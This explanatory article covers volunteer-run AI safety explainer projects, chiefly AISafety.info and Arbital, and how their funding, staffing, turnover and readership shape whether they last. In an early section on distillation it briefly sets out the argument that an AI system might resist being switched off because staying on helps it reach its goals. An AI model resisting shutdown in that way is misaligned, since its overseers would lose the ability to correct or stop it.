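# Volunteer-run AI safety explainer projects and how they are sustained

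## AI safety explainer projects and what it takes to sustain one

An AI safety explainer project is a website or reference work that explains existing ideas about the risks of advanced AI rather than presenting new research. Volunteers write and run many of these projects, often with small grants. The best documented is AISafety.info, also called Stampy, a site with about 300 questions and answers. Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, started it in the early 2020s. Grants have paid some of its editors, volunteers built its software, and the team once asked the public for money to keep the project going.

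### Why the field wants explainers

Most of what these sites explain relates to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. AISafety.info's *AI's goals may not match ours* defines the problem in much the same way but notes that the word is ambiguous. People who talk about aligning today's systems generally mean controlling their visible behaviour, such as stopping a chatbot from producing ethnic slurs or advising on how to get rid of a corpse. A company can make good progress on that and still not know whether a far more capable system would have the goals its makers wanted. Readers who think alignment only means controlling behaviour will find much of the writing about it baffling.

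That writing is also hard to navigate. Much of it first appeared as blog posts and comment threads on LessWrong (a forum about rationality and AI) and the Effective Altruism Forum (for people trying to work out how to do the most good), and the rest is in papers, books, podcasts and recorded talks. AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* lists well over a hundred items, including a 2014 book, university syllabuses, a short story and nine other lists of introductions. Beyond these introductions, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) organizes 800 links on technical research, and it leaves out policy and most work on misuse.

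The field has many introductions, but beginners lack a way to tell which one answers their question and which are out of date. The list's compilers warn that some entries are more than five years old, and that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has little on modern deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems.

Distillation is the field's word for rewriting scattered or difficult research as a clear, shorter explanation. Suppose a reader asks why an AI system would resist being switched off. The usual argument is that a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it is still running, so it could avoid shutdown without caring about survival for its own sake. Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, Bostrom made another, and forum writers have argued over both for years. A distiller reads all this, works out which steps the argument needs,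 finds the best objection, and writes a page with links to the originals. The page contains no new research, but the distiller has to know the existing research well enough to tell a simplification from a mistake.

Many newcomers ask an experienced person for guidance. But according to AISafety.info's *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, a recruitment notice for paid writers, pointing people to the right part of the field takes a lot of knowledge that is hard to acquire. A site that held this knowledge would spare the few who have it from repeatedly answering the same questions.

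### How AISafety.info began and what it covers

Volunteers were probably working on the site by the spring of 2021. That date is inferred from AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a 2023 funding application in which the team credited a community manager known as plex with holding the project together for the previous two and a half years. Volunteers worked in shared documents, code repositories and Miles's server on Discord, a group-chat service. Scene Wiki's *Rob Miles*, an index to the blog Astral Codex Ten, records a January 2022 notice that Miles needed volunteer writers for an "AI alignment explainer project".

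The name Stampy is a joke about an imagined AI whose only goal is to collect stamps. Some people told the volunteers that a cartoon stamp collector would put off serious readers, so they built a plainer version of the site at another address and later moved to aisafety.info. They also ran recurring forum threads where anyone could ask a basic question without embarrassment, and used the questions and the better replies as material for the site.

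AISafety.info has a narrower scope than its name suggests. *What is this site about?* limits the site to existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning dangers on the scale of human extinction that arise when future systems able to outsmart people act in ways nobody intended. The site does not cover topics such as biased hiring software or criminals' use of chatbots. Its stated aim is to inform people about the risk, not to advocate any particular policy. The answers are supposed to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree.

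That last promise is hard for a small team to keep. An answer with no false sentences can still break it if researchers take up a new position and nobody adds it to the page. The promise also fits a little awkwardly with some of the site's later writing. In AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, the team asked for comments on two new introductions and described them as a frank presentation of its own beliefs. One site can pursue both aims, but an editor checking a page would need to know which of them the page is supposed to meet.

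The 2023 applicants acknowledged that the project could go wrong in two ways. The site might never become good enough for a full launch, or it might succeed and do harm. It could do harm if common views in the AI safety community turned out to be mistaken, or if readers came to believe that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to align. This risk makes accuracy matter more than it would on a typical hobby site.

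### Questions, answers and readers

The team chose a question-and-answer format, but they wrote in the recruitment notice that lists of frequently asked questions tend to be either so long that readers cannot find their question or so short that the answer is missing. To address this, they used a custom interface. When a reader clicks on a question, the answer unfolds in place and related questions appear below it. A reader whose question is not there can type it into the search box and request an answer. The paid writers explained in AISafety.info's *New Distillations* (2023) that one of them would then work on it. The team was also building a chatbot to answer the many rare questions that no one would ever write up by hand.

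AISafety.info uses ordinary tools. Its page on the code-sharing service GitHub, under the name Stampy, describes Google Docs for editors, a web interface for readers and a chatbot written in Python. Each answer has its own Google document. In October 2023 the team posted *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, asking readers to find flaws before a full launch through Miles's YouTube channel. Any visitor could click an edit button next to an answer and comment on the document behind it. The team's list of the feedback it wanted began with factual and logical errors, especially non-obvious ones.

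The soft-launch post describes the intended readers as all audiences, from people who need the basic concepts, through those with objections, to those who want to join the research. One of the first commenters showed how hard it is to write for all of them. In the section for people new to AI safety, he read that AI systems were growing increasingly capable and asked, on behalf of a reader with no background, what kind of systems these were and what they were capable of. He thought the next lines, on superhuman skill and human extinction, would lose such a reader altogether. The team replied that a text for all audiences has to balance gaps in the argument against length, and that in this case they had room for a few more words and links.

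Another reader found the interface confusing. Opening a question added panels to the page, closing it did not remove them, and after a while the reader could not tell which question had led to which. The team agreed and said they already planned to change it.

By 2025 the team had added a more conventional introduction for one kind of reader, described in their feedback request as a reasonably smart member of the general public. The short version takes 16 minutes to read and is meant to work for someone who will read nothing else on the subject. The long version has 14 articles of three to five minutes each, roughly an hour in all, and leads into the rest of the site. LessWrong's dated index, *AI Alignment Intro Materials*, shows that articles from the series were posted there in April and May 2025.

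### Who does the work

The 2023 application is the fullest public account of who did what. Miles was to be quality control manager. Steven Kaas led the distillation fellows, who held three-month paid posts for writing and editing. The fellows and others made up a remote group of five to ten people. Plex looked after the community. Chris Canal, who had experience in software management and machine learning, was ready to lead the developers, who did what they could in their free time.

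The project paid for work on the text but relied on volunteers for the software, and the front end suffered. In the soft-launch post, the team admitted that it needed work and asked whether any reader would lead the redesign. The applicants said that a larger grant might let them hire developers and a chief executive.

Volunteers also wrote, and they could easily become employees. The team held writing events lasting a few days, where anyone could add content and good participants might become fellows. The third ran from 6 to 9 October 2023. Nobody in the application, paid or unpaid, had the title of maintainer, the person responsible for keeping published material correct and the site working. Fellows and volunteers did that work as part of their general editing.

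Despite its similar name, AISafety.com is a separate site, a directory of courses, communities, jobs and other resources. *Resources for AI Safety*, the post that introduced it, calls it a "list-of-lists". Søren Elverlin, who bought the domain in 2017, leads the project, and a preview version of its *About us* page lists a staff of 1.25 salaried employees and more than 30 volunteers. The two projects are partners and share some people, including plex.

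### Size and traffic

At its soft launch, the site had 280 published answers and hundreds more in draft. The funding application from about the same time gives the number as "approximately three hundred". A later version of the list of introductions, which cites a 2025 report, mentions more than 300 other articles on the site.

By these figures, the published collection hardly grew in well over a year, even with hundreds of drafts waiting. This is only weak evidence that little work was done, because the page count falls when an editor merges two weak answers into one good one or removes a page that is no longer true. The team also spent part of that period on the new introductions, which add at most a couple of dozen pages regardless of the work involved.

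The team has given two traffic figures, both from 2023. Kaas reported 15,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days in the comments under the funding application, after a reader asked for concrete analytics. The other figure was about 20,000 a month across the project's several web addresses. The gap may mean nothing, since someone who visited under two addresses could well be counted twice in the larger figure. Kaas thought his figure was little guide to longer-term traffic, because the team had not yet tried to draw attention to the site beyond a few link posts.

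The number of unique visitors also doesn't show how much people read. The 15,000 would include someone who left after one line as well as someone who read twenty answers and changed careers. The person who asked for analytics wanted to know how long visitors stayed and what kinds of people came, too, but Kaas's reply covered neither.

### Four conditions for a site that lasts

For a site like this, "sustainable" can mean up to four things: the site is online, new material appears, somebody refreshes the old material (checks each published answer against current knowledge and corrects it where needed), and people read it.

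A project that stays online may not be adding answers, checking old ones or attracting readers, and doing well at any one of these four things doesn't guarantee the others. For example, the founders of a hypothetical site called Ask About Alignment write 200 answers, pay for ten years of hosting and then all take other jobs. For a year the site stays online, but nobody adds or checks answers and almost nobody visits. Then a student gets the password and adds ten answers a month for a year. She never opens the old ones, and search engines send no one to the new ones. When she graduates, a retired engineer takes over. He checks all 320 answers and corrects 40 but adds none, and he gives up too, with the site still almost unread. Two years later a popular video links to the site and 50,000 people visit in a month, but nobody has checked the answers since the engineer left.

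Being online is usually necessary for the other three, but not always. If the hosting had lapsed, the student could still have posted her new answers on a forum, the engineer could have made his corrections in the shared documents behind the site, and readers could have kept finding copies elsewhere. Copies of some AISafety.info articles are available on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where the team has reposted them.

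The four also have different requirements. Plain web pages cost little to keep online and need an occasional repair. New answers need writers. A refresh needs someone who knows the field well enough to notice when a sentence is no longer true, and who is willing to fix it even though the page will look much the same. Readership depends on promotion, search engines or one lucky link, so a site can gain or lose most of its readers without any change to its pages.

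The evidence for AISafety.info is good on the first condition and weaker on the later ones. Longterm Wiki's *AISafety.info* holds a copy of the site's front page from 20 March 2026. The site was online, with an introduction, a chatbot, sections on alignment research and AI governance, a three-minute reader survey, and links for donating, writing or contributing code. The footer listed Ashgro Inc, a registered charity, as the project's legal home. The page didn't include the number of answers or visitors.

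AISafety.info was still publishing new material at about that time. The Alignment Research Feed, which collects new writing in the field, has an article from the site dated 26 February 2026 on representation theorems, results in decision theory that show when an agent's preferences can be described as maximising expected utility. This one article does not show how often the site was publishing.

It is much harder to tell from outside whether anyone was checking the old answers. Longterm Wiki's summary describes the site as regularly updated, but the stored front page has no revision dates to confirm this, and a casual visitor could write the same after seeing one new article. The last public traffic figures are from 2023. Before a Miles video came out, the team forecast that it would help bring the 2025 introductions between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views.

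### The public record

Nearly everything known about these projects comes from the people who ran them, mostly through announcements, grant applications and post-mortems, with some details from comment threads. The figure of 15,000 visitors, for example, is public because a reader asked for it. In a working draft of its "about" page, the AISafety.info team noted a plan for another article on who writes the site, who funds it and how it started. The team suggested leaving that article unlisted and linking to it from the footer.

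The AISafety.info team knows things that no outsider could and has been candid about weaknesses, but what it chose to write down depended on what it needed at the time. Grant applicants want to show progress, and the team's 2023 application mentions "visible steady progress". Emergency fundraisers have to show danger, as in *Keep Stampy Alive*, where a self-described skeleton crew sought $40,000 and had raised $395. Both descriptions may have been fair when the team wrote them, but part of the contrast comes from the purpose of each document, so the two together don't establish a decline. Anyone could have opened the site in October 2023 and counted the live answers, which makes that number safer to rely on than the visitor figures, which nobody outside the team could check.

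## Why many people want explainers and few write them

A site like AISafety.info depends on people who write answers that everyone else can read for nothing. Economists have a standard argument that volunteers will supply too little of anything like that. They call it a public good, which means that nobody can easily keep others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for the next. *Analysis of a Dynamic Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Public Good Game* (2018) gives Wikipedia as an example. Applied to explainers, the argument goes like this:

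1. Anyone can read an explainer free, whether or not they helped to write it.
2. The writer bears the cost, mostly in hours.
3. Little credit goes to someone who wrote or corrected a page that many people have edited.
4. So people who would like the page to exist tend to wait for somebody else to write it, and too few pages get written.

### How well the argument holds up

The people who run these sites choose to keep them free to read. A paywall would make little sense for AISafety.info because its purpose is to inform the public about a risk.

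People who write explainers get less back than contributors to most public goods do. Neighbours who chip in for a street lamp benefit from its light, but someone who can write a sound page on why an AI system might resist being switched off already understands the subject and doesn't need the page. Writing it may save them from answering the question again, and some people learn by explaining, but these are small benefits for several evenings' work.

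Zhang and Zhu (2007), in *Group Size and Incentive to Contribute*, put the free-riding argument into a small model. Each of n people can contribute at a fixed cost c. A contributor gets a warm glow w, the plain pleasure of having helped, which is smaller than c. They also get some extra use out of the improved good, U′, which shrinks as more people contribute. If k is the fraction of people who contribute, people keep joining until

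w + U′(nk) = c.

Group size appears in this equation only as part of nk, the number of contributors, so a bigger audience doesn't produce more writers. Suppose U′ is 10 divided by the square root of nk, the cost is 3 and the warm glow is 2. Then 100 people contribute, whether the group has 1,000 members or 100,000. If the warm glow falls to 1, only 25 people contribute.

People do write explainers, although the simple model predicts that experts who don't need the page won't. For these experts, U′ is close to zero, and the warm glow alone is smaller than the effort of writing. The 2018 paper on public-good games distinguishes a strong free-rider hypothesis, in which volunteers provide practically nothing, from a weak one, in which they provide too little. Experiments support only the weak one, so contributors must be getting something that the simple model leaves out.

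In *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, Zhang and Zhu (2011) suggest that contributors get a social benefit that grows with the size of the group. They tested this using the Chinese government's block of Wikipedia in mainland China in October 2005. Contributors to the Chinese-language edition in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit it. If free riding were the main force, they should have contributed more after the block, because there were fewer people to leave the work to. Zhang and Zhu found that they instead cut their contributions by 42.8 percent on average, and that those who cared most about social benefits cut back the most.

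Zhu gave two possible reasons in CBS News' *How Chinese Wikipedia Proved that Benefits, Not Size, Matter*. Contributors may enjoy interacting with one another, and the work may feel more meaningful when more people will read it. The block took away fellow editors and readers on the same day, so it's impossible to tell from the study which loss mattered more. Some of the drop may also have occurred because fewer mainland editors meant less new text for others to correct.

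Either way, a new site is at a disadvantage because it starts with hardly any readers or writers and needs each group to attract the other.

### Arbital

Arbital was meant to be a successor to Wikipedia. *Arbital postmortem* (2018), by its founder, the programmer Alexei Andreev, describes how it failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, pitched the idea to Andreev in 2014. Andreev looked into similar projects, found that almost all of them were dead, and at first said no.

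In January 2015, he changed his mind because he had no better startup idea. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. Each page would explain one concept, and the software would arrange pages into a course based on what the reader already knew. Tools for debate, ratings and a reputation system would come later. Yudkowsky's description of the whole plan was 55 pages long.

The team most wanted to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site about it, with Yudkowsky as its main author, would never become widely used or respected. In 2016, after Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar had joined, they turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics, a subject with far more potential writers. People loved the idea, but Andreev took some time to realise that they all wanted to read such explanations and almost none of them would write any, even those who could.

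Arbital's team threw a writing party and approached forums and individuals. Eric Bruylant, who had experience with Wikipedia's community, looked after contributors part time in a chat channel. At the site's height, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. It had roughly 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom arrived through a redirect from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Yudkowsky wrote a new guide to the theorem, which many people read and loved, and Nate Soares wrote one on logarithms. The team wanted to publish guides of that standard often, but few people had both the skill and the time to write them for free.

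Arbital, a for-profit software company, raised $300,000 in August 2016 from about nine investors, most of whom trusted Yudkowsky. Its outside writers were unpaid. One commenter on the post-mortem, who had startup experience, pointed out that a company can pay for content. At a hypothetical $500 a page, a third of the money would have bought 200 pages, while the developers were trying that year to tune their course-building software on about 30. Arbital is therefore evidence of how much people will write unpaid, but not of how much they would write for a fee.

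By the time the money came in, the team was stuck. Yudkowsky was officially an adviser, but he decided which features to build and how, often overruling the others. He wasn't in the office every day, so they spent a lot of time waiting for him. He was also the only person making serious use of the product, so they got little feedback from anyone else. The other three took over the decisions and switched from explanations to debate, with pages where readers could assign a probability to a claim. After that, nobody was in charge, and they discussed every feature in minute detail.

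Andreev burned out at the start of 2017 and spent a month playing video games. He came back convinced that people wouldn't put work into better debates any more than they would into maths pages. Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue with the existing plan, and they left. Andreev carried on alone with a blogging platform, reasoning that people will readily do what they already do. He wrote to more than 100 maths bloggers, and a good number replied with enthusiasm, but from the summer onwards he often couldn't make himself work on the platform. By early 2018 he was closing the company and handing its software to MIRI.

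The public-good argument partly explains what happened at Arbital, but the site also made contributing harder in ways that had nothing to do with free riding. In comments on Andreev's earlier post, *What's up with Arbital?* (2017), several readers said they had thought the site was closed to newcomers. Visitors could only propose comments, which the page's owner then had to approve. One reader offered to start slowly on some set theory if somebody persuaded them. Andreev, apparently, replied that he wasn't into persuading people, and the reader forgot about it for a while. The team had already given up on maths by then, which may explain the reply. Yudkowsky, responding to the post-mortem, said that he had designed incentives for writers from the start, that the team had run out of time to build them, and that he had never expected the existing versions to attract many users.

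Having a dozen regular writers was a failure only by Arbital's own standard. If a dozen people together wrote three pages a week, they could match the number of answers on AISafety.info in about two years.

### A known asker and quick thanks

In 2016 the Arbital team asked Qiaochu Yuan, among others, to write maths pages. He said he would think about it, but as far as he remembered, he made at most a few minor edits. Yet he found it almost too easy to write for Math StackExchange, a site where people post maths questions and readers vote on the answers. He tried to explain the difference in a comment on *Arbital postmortem*.

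When Yuan answers a question on Math StackExchange, he soon gets votes and perhaps a thank-you, and everyone can see whom he has helped. The asker has already chosen the topic, and Yuan can aim his explanation at whatever is confusing them. An Arbital page seemed to him more like a Wikipedia article, because he would have to choose the topic, wouldn't know the reader and would get no credit. Andreev had noticed the same difference in 2017, when he wrote that answering a question is quick and brings instant credit, while a wiki page takes a long time and brings little.

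Yuan's second objection was to the work itself. If he wrote a few pages of a longer series, his explanations would depend on other people's pages that he hadn't checked, and he would have to fit their framing of the subject. If he wrote the whole series, he would have to keep all the earlier pages in mind while imagining what some abstract reader had made of them. He thought he would have felt differently if asked to explain logarithms to Alice, then Bob, then Charlie.

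Yuan couldn't remember how much of this he had told the team at the time. He thought that if he had left anything out, it was because he was worse then at noticing what put him off and felt mild pressure to be enthusiastic. Several commenters thought Arbital could have saved itself years by asking people beforehand whether they would write. Yuan would have said he'd think about it, so asking for one finished page by the end of the month would have been a better test.

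AISafety.info's format is closer to Math StackExchange's than to Arbital's. Visitors' requests spare the writer from choosing a topic, but the other rewards are mostly missing. The visitor has typed into a search box and may never return, and the answer has to suit all audiences, so the writer can't tailor it to the person who asked. When AISafety.info invited comments on its answers in 2023, it asked first for mistakes. That is sensible for accuracy, but it means the response a writer is most likely to get from a reader is a correction. The footer of AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* credits the site collectively to "a global team of specialists and volunteers".

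The team's forum threads for basic questions came closer to what Yuan liked, because the asker could reply and other readers could vote. But the organisers suggested that people might sometimes write longer answers that also covered similar questions. Such answers are useful for a reference site, but the writer is then partly writing for an abstract reader again instead of for Alice. The alternative is to let people write for Alice and have an editor rework the reply for everyone else. This leaves the editor with the thankless part of the job, though the distillation fellows at AISafety.info were paid for it.

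### Why Wikipedia found its writers

Wikipedia seems to contradict this account. Its articles are free, strangers rewrite them, and nobody signs them, yet volunteers have written millions. To explain this, Benjamin Mako Hill (2013) compared Wikipedia with seven earlier attempts at a collaborative online encyclopedia in *Almost Wikipedia*, using 11 interviews, mainly with the projects' founders, and about 3,000 pages of archives. He concluded that Wikipedia attracted contributors because people already knew what an encyclopedia was, contributing was easy, and articles had no visible owners.

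The last of these is the opposite of what Yuan wanted. Nieman Lab's *The contribution conundrum* (2011), a report of a talk by Hill, suggests that missing credit might help because people feel less pressure to write something brilliant when they don't have to put their name to an article. They can add one sentence and never come back, and an encyclopedia can be built from many such additions.

The two accounts are compatible because the jobs differ in size. Someone who gives up three evenings might need thanks, even if someone who corrects a date doesn't. An encyclopedia article can grow a sentence at a time because it is largely a collection of facts, but an explanation is harder to build that way. If a casual contributor adds a paragraph to the middle of the argument about shutdown, the next step may no longer follow.

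Wikipedia's editors may also get more credit than its readers can see. One of the first registered users of Czech Wikipedia commented on the post-mortem that a dedicated community wrote most of the encyclopedia, and he called the popular picture of a random crowd clicking the edit button nonsense. He said the community's members gained feedback, status, official roles and a fair amount of power. He saw almost no thinking about this in Arbital. Andreev broadly agreed, though he pointed to Bruylant's part-time work.

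Hill also found that only Wikipedia, of the eight projects, didn't build its own technology. Its founders, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger, spent their time asking people for articles instead. One founder of a rival project told Hill they had assumed that "content was the community's job. But there was no community." Nieman Lab published that remark in October 2011, a little over three years before Andreev started coding.

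Hill's explanations are plausible but unproven, because Wikipedia is the only great success among the eight cases and almost anything unique to it could look like the cause. Hill also notes in his doctoral thesis, *Essays on volunteer mobilization in peer production*, that the vast majority of attempts at this kind of collaboration never attract even a second contributor. Wikipedia has the further advantage of a huge readership. If one reader in 10,000 had the temperament to write reference pages for strangers, a site with 100 million readers would have 10,000 potential writers, while AISafety.info, with the 15,000 monthly visitors Kaas reported in 2023, would have one or two. A small explainer project therefore can't count on finding volunteer writers among its own readers.

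### The rescue of Arbital's pages

Arbital's text survived after the company closed, but by early 2025 its website barely worked. Nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. The LessWrong team, who are paid staff, worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong, and announced the result that February in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words. Of the 19 pages the team recommended most highly, 16 are about advanced AI and how to align it, the subject Arbital had played down to reach a wider public.

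Some of Arbital's software moved to LessWrong as well. Readers can still follow its guided paths and see which pages a topic requires, but nobody can use those features for new pages. LessWrong used to let readers vote on individual wiki edits to encourage good ones, but the team admitted that this "didn't quite work out". Readers can now like a whole page, which affects its place in the listings but not the writer's reputation score.

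The team also adopted Arbital's "lenses", alternative versions of a page that appear as tabs beside the original. Someone who thinks they can explain a concept better can write their own version without overwriting anyone else's, and it can become the main one if readers prefer it. That gives an author some of the control Yuan missed. The team set a much higher bar for edits to the best imported pages, especially those in a single author's voice. This protects good writing from careless changes but makes it harder for a passing volunteer to correct outdated claims.

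## Contributor turnover and dependence on a few people

Contributor turnover is the rate at which contributors leave and others take their places. The truck factor, also called the bus factor (*Knowledge Islands*, 2024), is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. Programmers coined the term by imagining those people being hit by a truck.

Suppose ten writers and a coordinator called Dana run a site. Dana recruits the writers, teaches them the house style, knows which drafts are waiting for whom, and is the only person who can log in to the hosting account. The site's truck factor (the smallest number of people whose departure would stall it) is one. In the first year, all ten writers leave and Dana replaces them. Turnover is 91 percent (ten of eleven people), but the site keeps publishing. The truck factor is still one in the second year, when the writers all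 stay and Dana leaves. Turnover is only 9 percent, but nobody hands out drafts or replies to applicants, and nobody can fix the hosting when it breaks.

Turnover can still hurt the site indirectly, because Dana has to train every replacement. Training ten new writers a year at 20 hours each would take 200 hours. If she has five free hours a week, or 260 a year, that would leave her little more than an hour a week for everything else. The site survives turnover only if she doesn't burn out. People in similar jobs have, including Arbital's founder and later the volunteer editors of Distill, an online journal about machine learning.

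### Who held AISafety.info together

At AISafety.info, plex, Steven Kaas and Rob Miles shared Dana's job, with plex responsible for the community, Kaas for the fellows and Miles for quality control. In its 2023 funding application, the team called plex "the glue holding the project together".

The team planned for high turnover among its writers. If it had filled five of its three-month fellowships with new people every quarter, 20 people would have held them in a year. Someone had to find and prepare the new writers. Kaas recruited for the second round of fellowships at one of the site's writing events in June 2023. According to AISafety.info's announcement, he would be online for all three days to lead the event, and anyone unsure whether a question suited the site could check with him.

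The team tried to spread this work. In its first call for fellows, AISafety.info invited applicants to help newcomers settle in and to comment on each other's drafts. It said it would take good feedback into account when choosing fellows. A fellow who had already trained two or three people would be a plausible replacement for Kaas.

It's hard to give the site a single truck factor because losing different people would affect different things. If Kaas had left in 2023, new answers would probably have slowed, but the old ones would have stayed online. If Miles had left, the site would have lost the planned launch on his YouTube channel, and no one else on the team could have supplied that audience. Plex's departure is the hardest to assess, because "glue" presumably means work like noticing that a volunteer has gone quiet or introducing a programmer to a writer, which nobody writes down for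 a successor.

Plex also appears to own the website's hosting account. In StampyAI's *Stampy UI*, the public code for the website, the instructions for adding a web address include logging in to a hosting dashboard "owned by @plexish", and that line was still there in a version updated in January 2026. This looks like Dana's password problem, but it is probably less serious. Plex may have shared the login with others, and routine updates go out automatically through GitHub. The licence also lets anyone reuse the code, so a developer with access to the answers could set up a copy under a new hosting account in an afternoon or so. Only whoever controls the domain name could point aisafety.info to that copy.

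### Who was still there in 2026

Nobody has published a staff history, and the available traces are uneven. They are better for some people than for others.

Plex's name was still on the hosting account in January 2026, which suggests he was still connected to the project but doesn't show how much work he was doing. Miles was still involved when the AISafety.info team, by then a skeleton crew, appealed for donations and promised to finish a video with him. Kaas signed the 2023 announcements and answered questions about them, but the site's footer names no one, so a visitor in 2026 could not tell whether he still led the writers.

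Chris Canal's role was unclear even in 2023. The team told funders he was ready to lead the developers, but AISafety.info's soft-launch post asked readers for someone to lead the redesign. Canal's job may have depended on a grant for developers that the team had requested but not received, or he may have wanted help with just the redesign.

Someone was maintaining StampyAI's code in early 2026. An older copy of its instructions mostly covers how to install the software. The January 2026 version adds a map of the code, a list of the files a newcomer should know and a warning about a command that may fail on Windows. A volunteer who has never met the original developers could start from these instructions, so the additions probably reduced the site's dependence on those developers more than one extra programmer would have.

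The chatbot's collection of alignment writing had less visible upkeep. In August 2024, the change history of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* listed three contributors and 302 changes, the latest about nine months old. The maintainers may have left, or they may have moved the live collection elsewhere. The number of changes is also a poor guide to effort, because the latest was a file upload, which takes one command.

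On the writing side, an Effective Altruism Forum user called Algon answered critics. One reader objected that the forecasting site Metaculus does not collect expert predictions, and Algon agreed to reword the article. After another complaint, the team removed a claim about self-driving cars from the site while Algon looked into it. The 2023 application does not name Algon, but it does not name the fellows either, so Algon may already have been one.

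Even a complete set of change histories would include a programmer who fixed typos but leave out a coordinator who persuaded volunteers not to quit. Much of the editing happens in Google documents and never appears in the public code. The Alignment Research Feed credits the February 2026 article on representation theorems to "Stampy", which could be anyone on the team. Departures are even harder to see, because most volunteers don't announce that they are leaving. They reply more slowly and miss a call, and it can be a year before anyone notices that they have left.

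Contributors may also return after a long silence. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) used truck factors to identify the most important developers of open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse) and then studied their breaks. According to the summary in *Myth* (2024), every core developer in the 18 projects took at least one break, and 45 percent disengaged completely for a year or more. A list of people who had left AISafety.info in any given month could therefore include some who later returned.

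### When leaving is a success

When a volunteer leaves AISafety.info for paid safety work, the site loses a contributor, but that person may then do more to serve its aim of reducing the risk from AI. The team expected some departures of this kind. In the first call for fellows, it described writing for the site as a good on-ramp for aspiring researchers.

At least one fellow, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as markov, took that route. He explained dozens of concepts for AISafety.info and helped build its chatbot. He also wrote scripts for Rational Animations, which makes videos about AI safety, and became the main author of the AI Safety Atlas, a free online textbook of more than 600 pages. In a 2025 funding application, the textbook's team reported that more than 400 students had used it, including about 250 a year at ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses.

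If AISafety.info lost a good editor and the field gained a textbook, that was probably a good exchange. It's less clear how much credit the fellowship deserves. Markov already had a background in software and security, and someone able to write a 600-page textbook might well have entered the field without the fellowship. He also isn't a typical fellow. The two rounds in 2023 offered about ten places in total, and he is easy to trace because he needed to describe his career to funders, while a fellow who went back to an office job had no reason to publish the fact.

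The move also created another project that depended on one person. The Atlas had advisers and several contributing authors, but Markov was its only full-time worker, and he handled everything from the text to the website. The team wrote that this severely constrained them and asked for enough money to hire contractors. If Markov left for a research post, the Atlas would have much the same problem AISafety.info had when he left, with fewer colleagues to take over.

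So a departure can help the field but hurt the site. If Dana, the site's coordinator, loses her best writer to a research institute, she can be delighted and still need to find 20 hours to train somebody new. She might reasonably accept this as part of running a site that helps people enter the field. But then the site has to set aside hours, and possibly money, for constant training, and it needs someone who won't leave for a similar job.

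### How Wikipedia lost its newcomers

The best-known research on keeping volunteers concerns Wikipedia. The number of active editors on its English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) examines whether Wikipedia was attracting worse newcomers or driving good ones away.

To separate the two, they drew a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Experienced volunteers helped them judge each newcomer's first editing session without seeing its date. They sorted the newcomers into vandals, jokers, well-meaning people whose edits were not useful, and people whose edits were valuable. They classed the last two groups as "desirable" newcomers.

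The share of desirable newcomers fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady. But Wikipedia's treatment of them changed. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had at least one of their first edits undone rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. The share still contributing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent and did not recover.

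Halfaker and colleagues then used a regression on 1,708 desirable newcomers to estimate how early experiences were related to staying. Having an edit undone was associated with roughly 40 percent lower odds of staying (coefficient −0.50), while receiving a message from another editor was associated with about twice the odds. Having an edit undone by someone using an automated or semi-automated tool appeared worse than having it undone by someone working by hand, but that estimate was very imprecise.

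None of this proves that rejection caused people to leave. The desirable group includes well-meaning people who wrote unusable text, and they may have been more likely both to have edits undone and to lose interest regardless. Messages could be linked to staying partly because newcomers who stay for several weeks have more time to receive one. The odds of staying also fell from year to year after the researchers allowed for rejection, so something else was causing people to leave as well.

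The evidence on replies to newcomers makes the explanation more convincing, though. Wikipedia editors whose edits are undone are expected to raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did this in 2010, established editors who had undone the edit by hand replied 56 percent of the time, while those who had used Huggle, a program for judging and undoing edits as fast as possible, replied 7 percent of the time.

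Wikipedia could have been a special case because of its size. TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill (2018), in *Revisiting “The Rise and Decline” in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated the tests on hundreds of active wikis hosted by Wikia, a company that lets fans and hobbyists set up their own. They reproduced the findings they had the data to test. This makes it more likely that rejection also deters newcomers on smaller sites, but this evidence is also observational, not from an experiment that rejected some newcomers at random.

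### Truck factors in open-source software

In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016), Avelino and colleagues tried to measure the truck factor of software projects. They used each project's change history to estimate which developers knew each file well. Their algorithm removes the developer who is the expert on the most files, then the next, and stops once more than half of the files have no expert left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed by then.

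Suppose Dana's ten writers cover 300 answers, with one expert for each. Ana is the expert on 100, Ben on 64, and the other eight writers on 17 each. Removing Ana leaves 100 answers without an expert, which is under half. Removing Ben as well brings the total to 164, which is more than half, so the truck factor is two. Dana has written no answers, so her departure would not change the algorithm's result. The algorithm would also leave out much of what plex did at AISafety.info.

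Avelino and colleagues found that 45 of the systems they studied, or 34 percent, had a truck factor of one, and another 31 percent had a truck factor of two. These included widely used programs such as D3, which draws charts on web pages, and Elasticsearch, a search engine. By this measure, successful projects commonly depend on one or two people.

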